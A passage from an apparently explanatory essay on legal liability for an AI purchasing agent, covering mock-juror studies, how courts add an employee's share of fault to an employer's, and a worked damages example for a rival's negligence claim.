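The mock jurors answered online alone, while real jurors hear evidence and discuss it with each other. Real jurors may also be tougher on businesses. Nguyen and colleagues cite Valerie Hans's finding that jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. Many of the questions in the rival's case would never reach a jury, because judges decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care and whether the law recognises a claim for purely financial loss.

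Experiments with small payments are also hard to apply to a company. The wholesaler's managers have more money at stake, and they answer to insurers and regulators. Plant managers became less careful when a court decision protected their parent companies, but that decision changed who paid. None of these experiments tested whether managers who are told their software is a legal person supervise it as carefully as managers who are told it is a tool.

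How courts treat the blame jurors assign could matter as much as the blame itself. When an American employer is legally responsible for an employee's wrong, it must generally pay for the whole share of fault the jury assigns to that employee. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 per cent passed the threshold at which the employer could owe the full damages.

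Suppose a jury valued the rival's negligence claim at $6 million and assigned 40 per cent of the fault to the purchasing agent, 40 per cent to the wholesaler and 20 per cent to the software firm. If the agent were a legal person that alone owed its share, the rival would collect $2.4 million from the wholesaler, $1.2 million from the software firm and the agent's $200,000, a total of $3.8 million. If the court treated the agent like an employee and added its share to the wholesaler's, the rival would collect the full $6 million.

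If the judge instead told the jurors that the agent was a tool and could not be at fault, they might split its share of the blame equally between the wholesaler and the rival, perhaps because the rival had never agreed on a password with its suppliers. The rival would then collect $4.8 million, which is $1.2 million less than it would get if the jury could blame the software and the wholesaler had to pay for the software's share.
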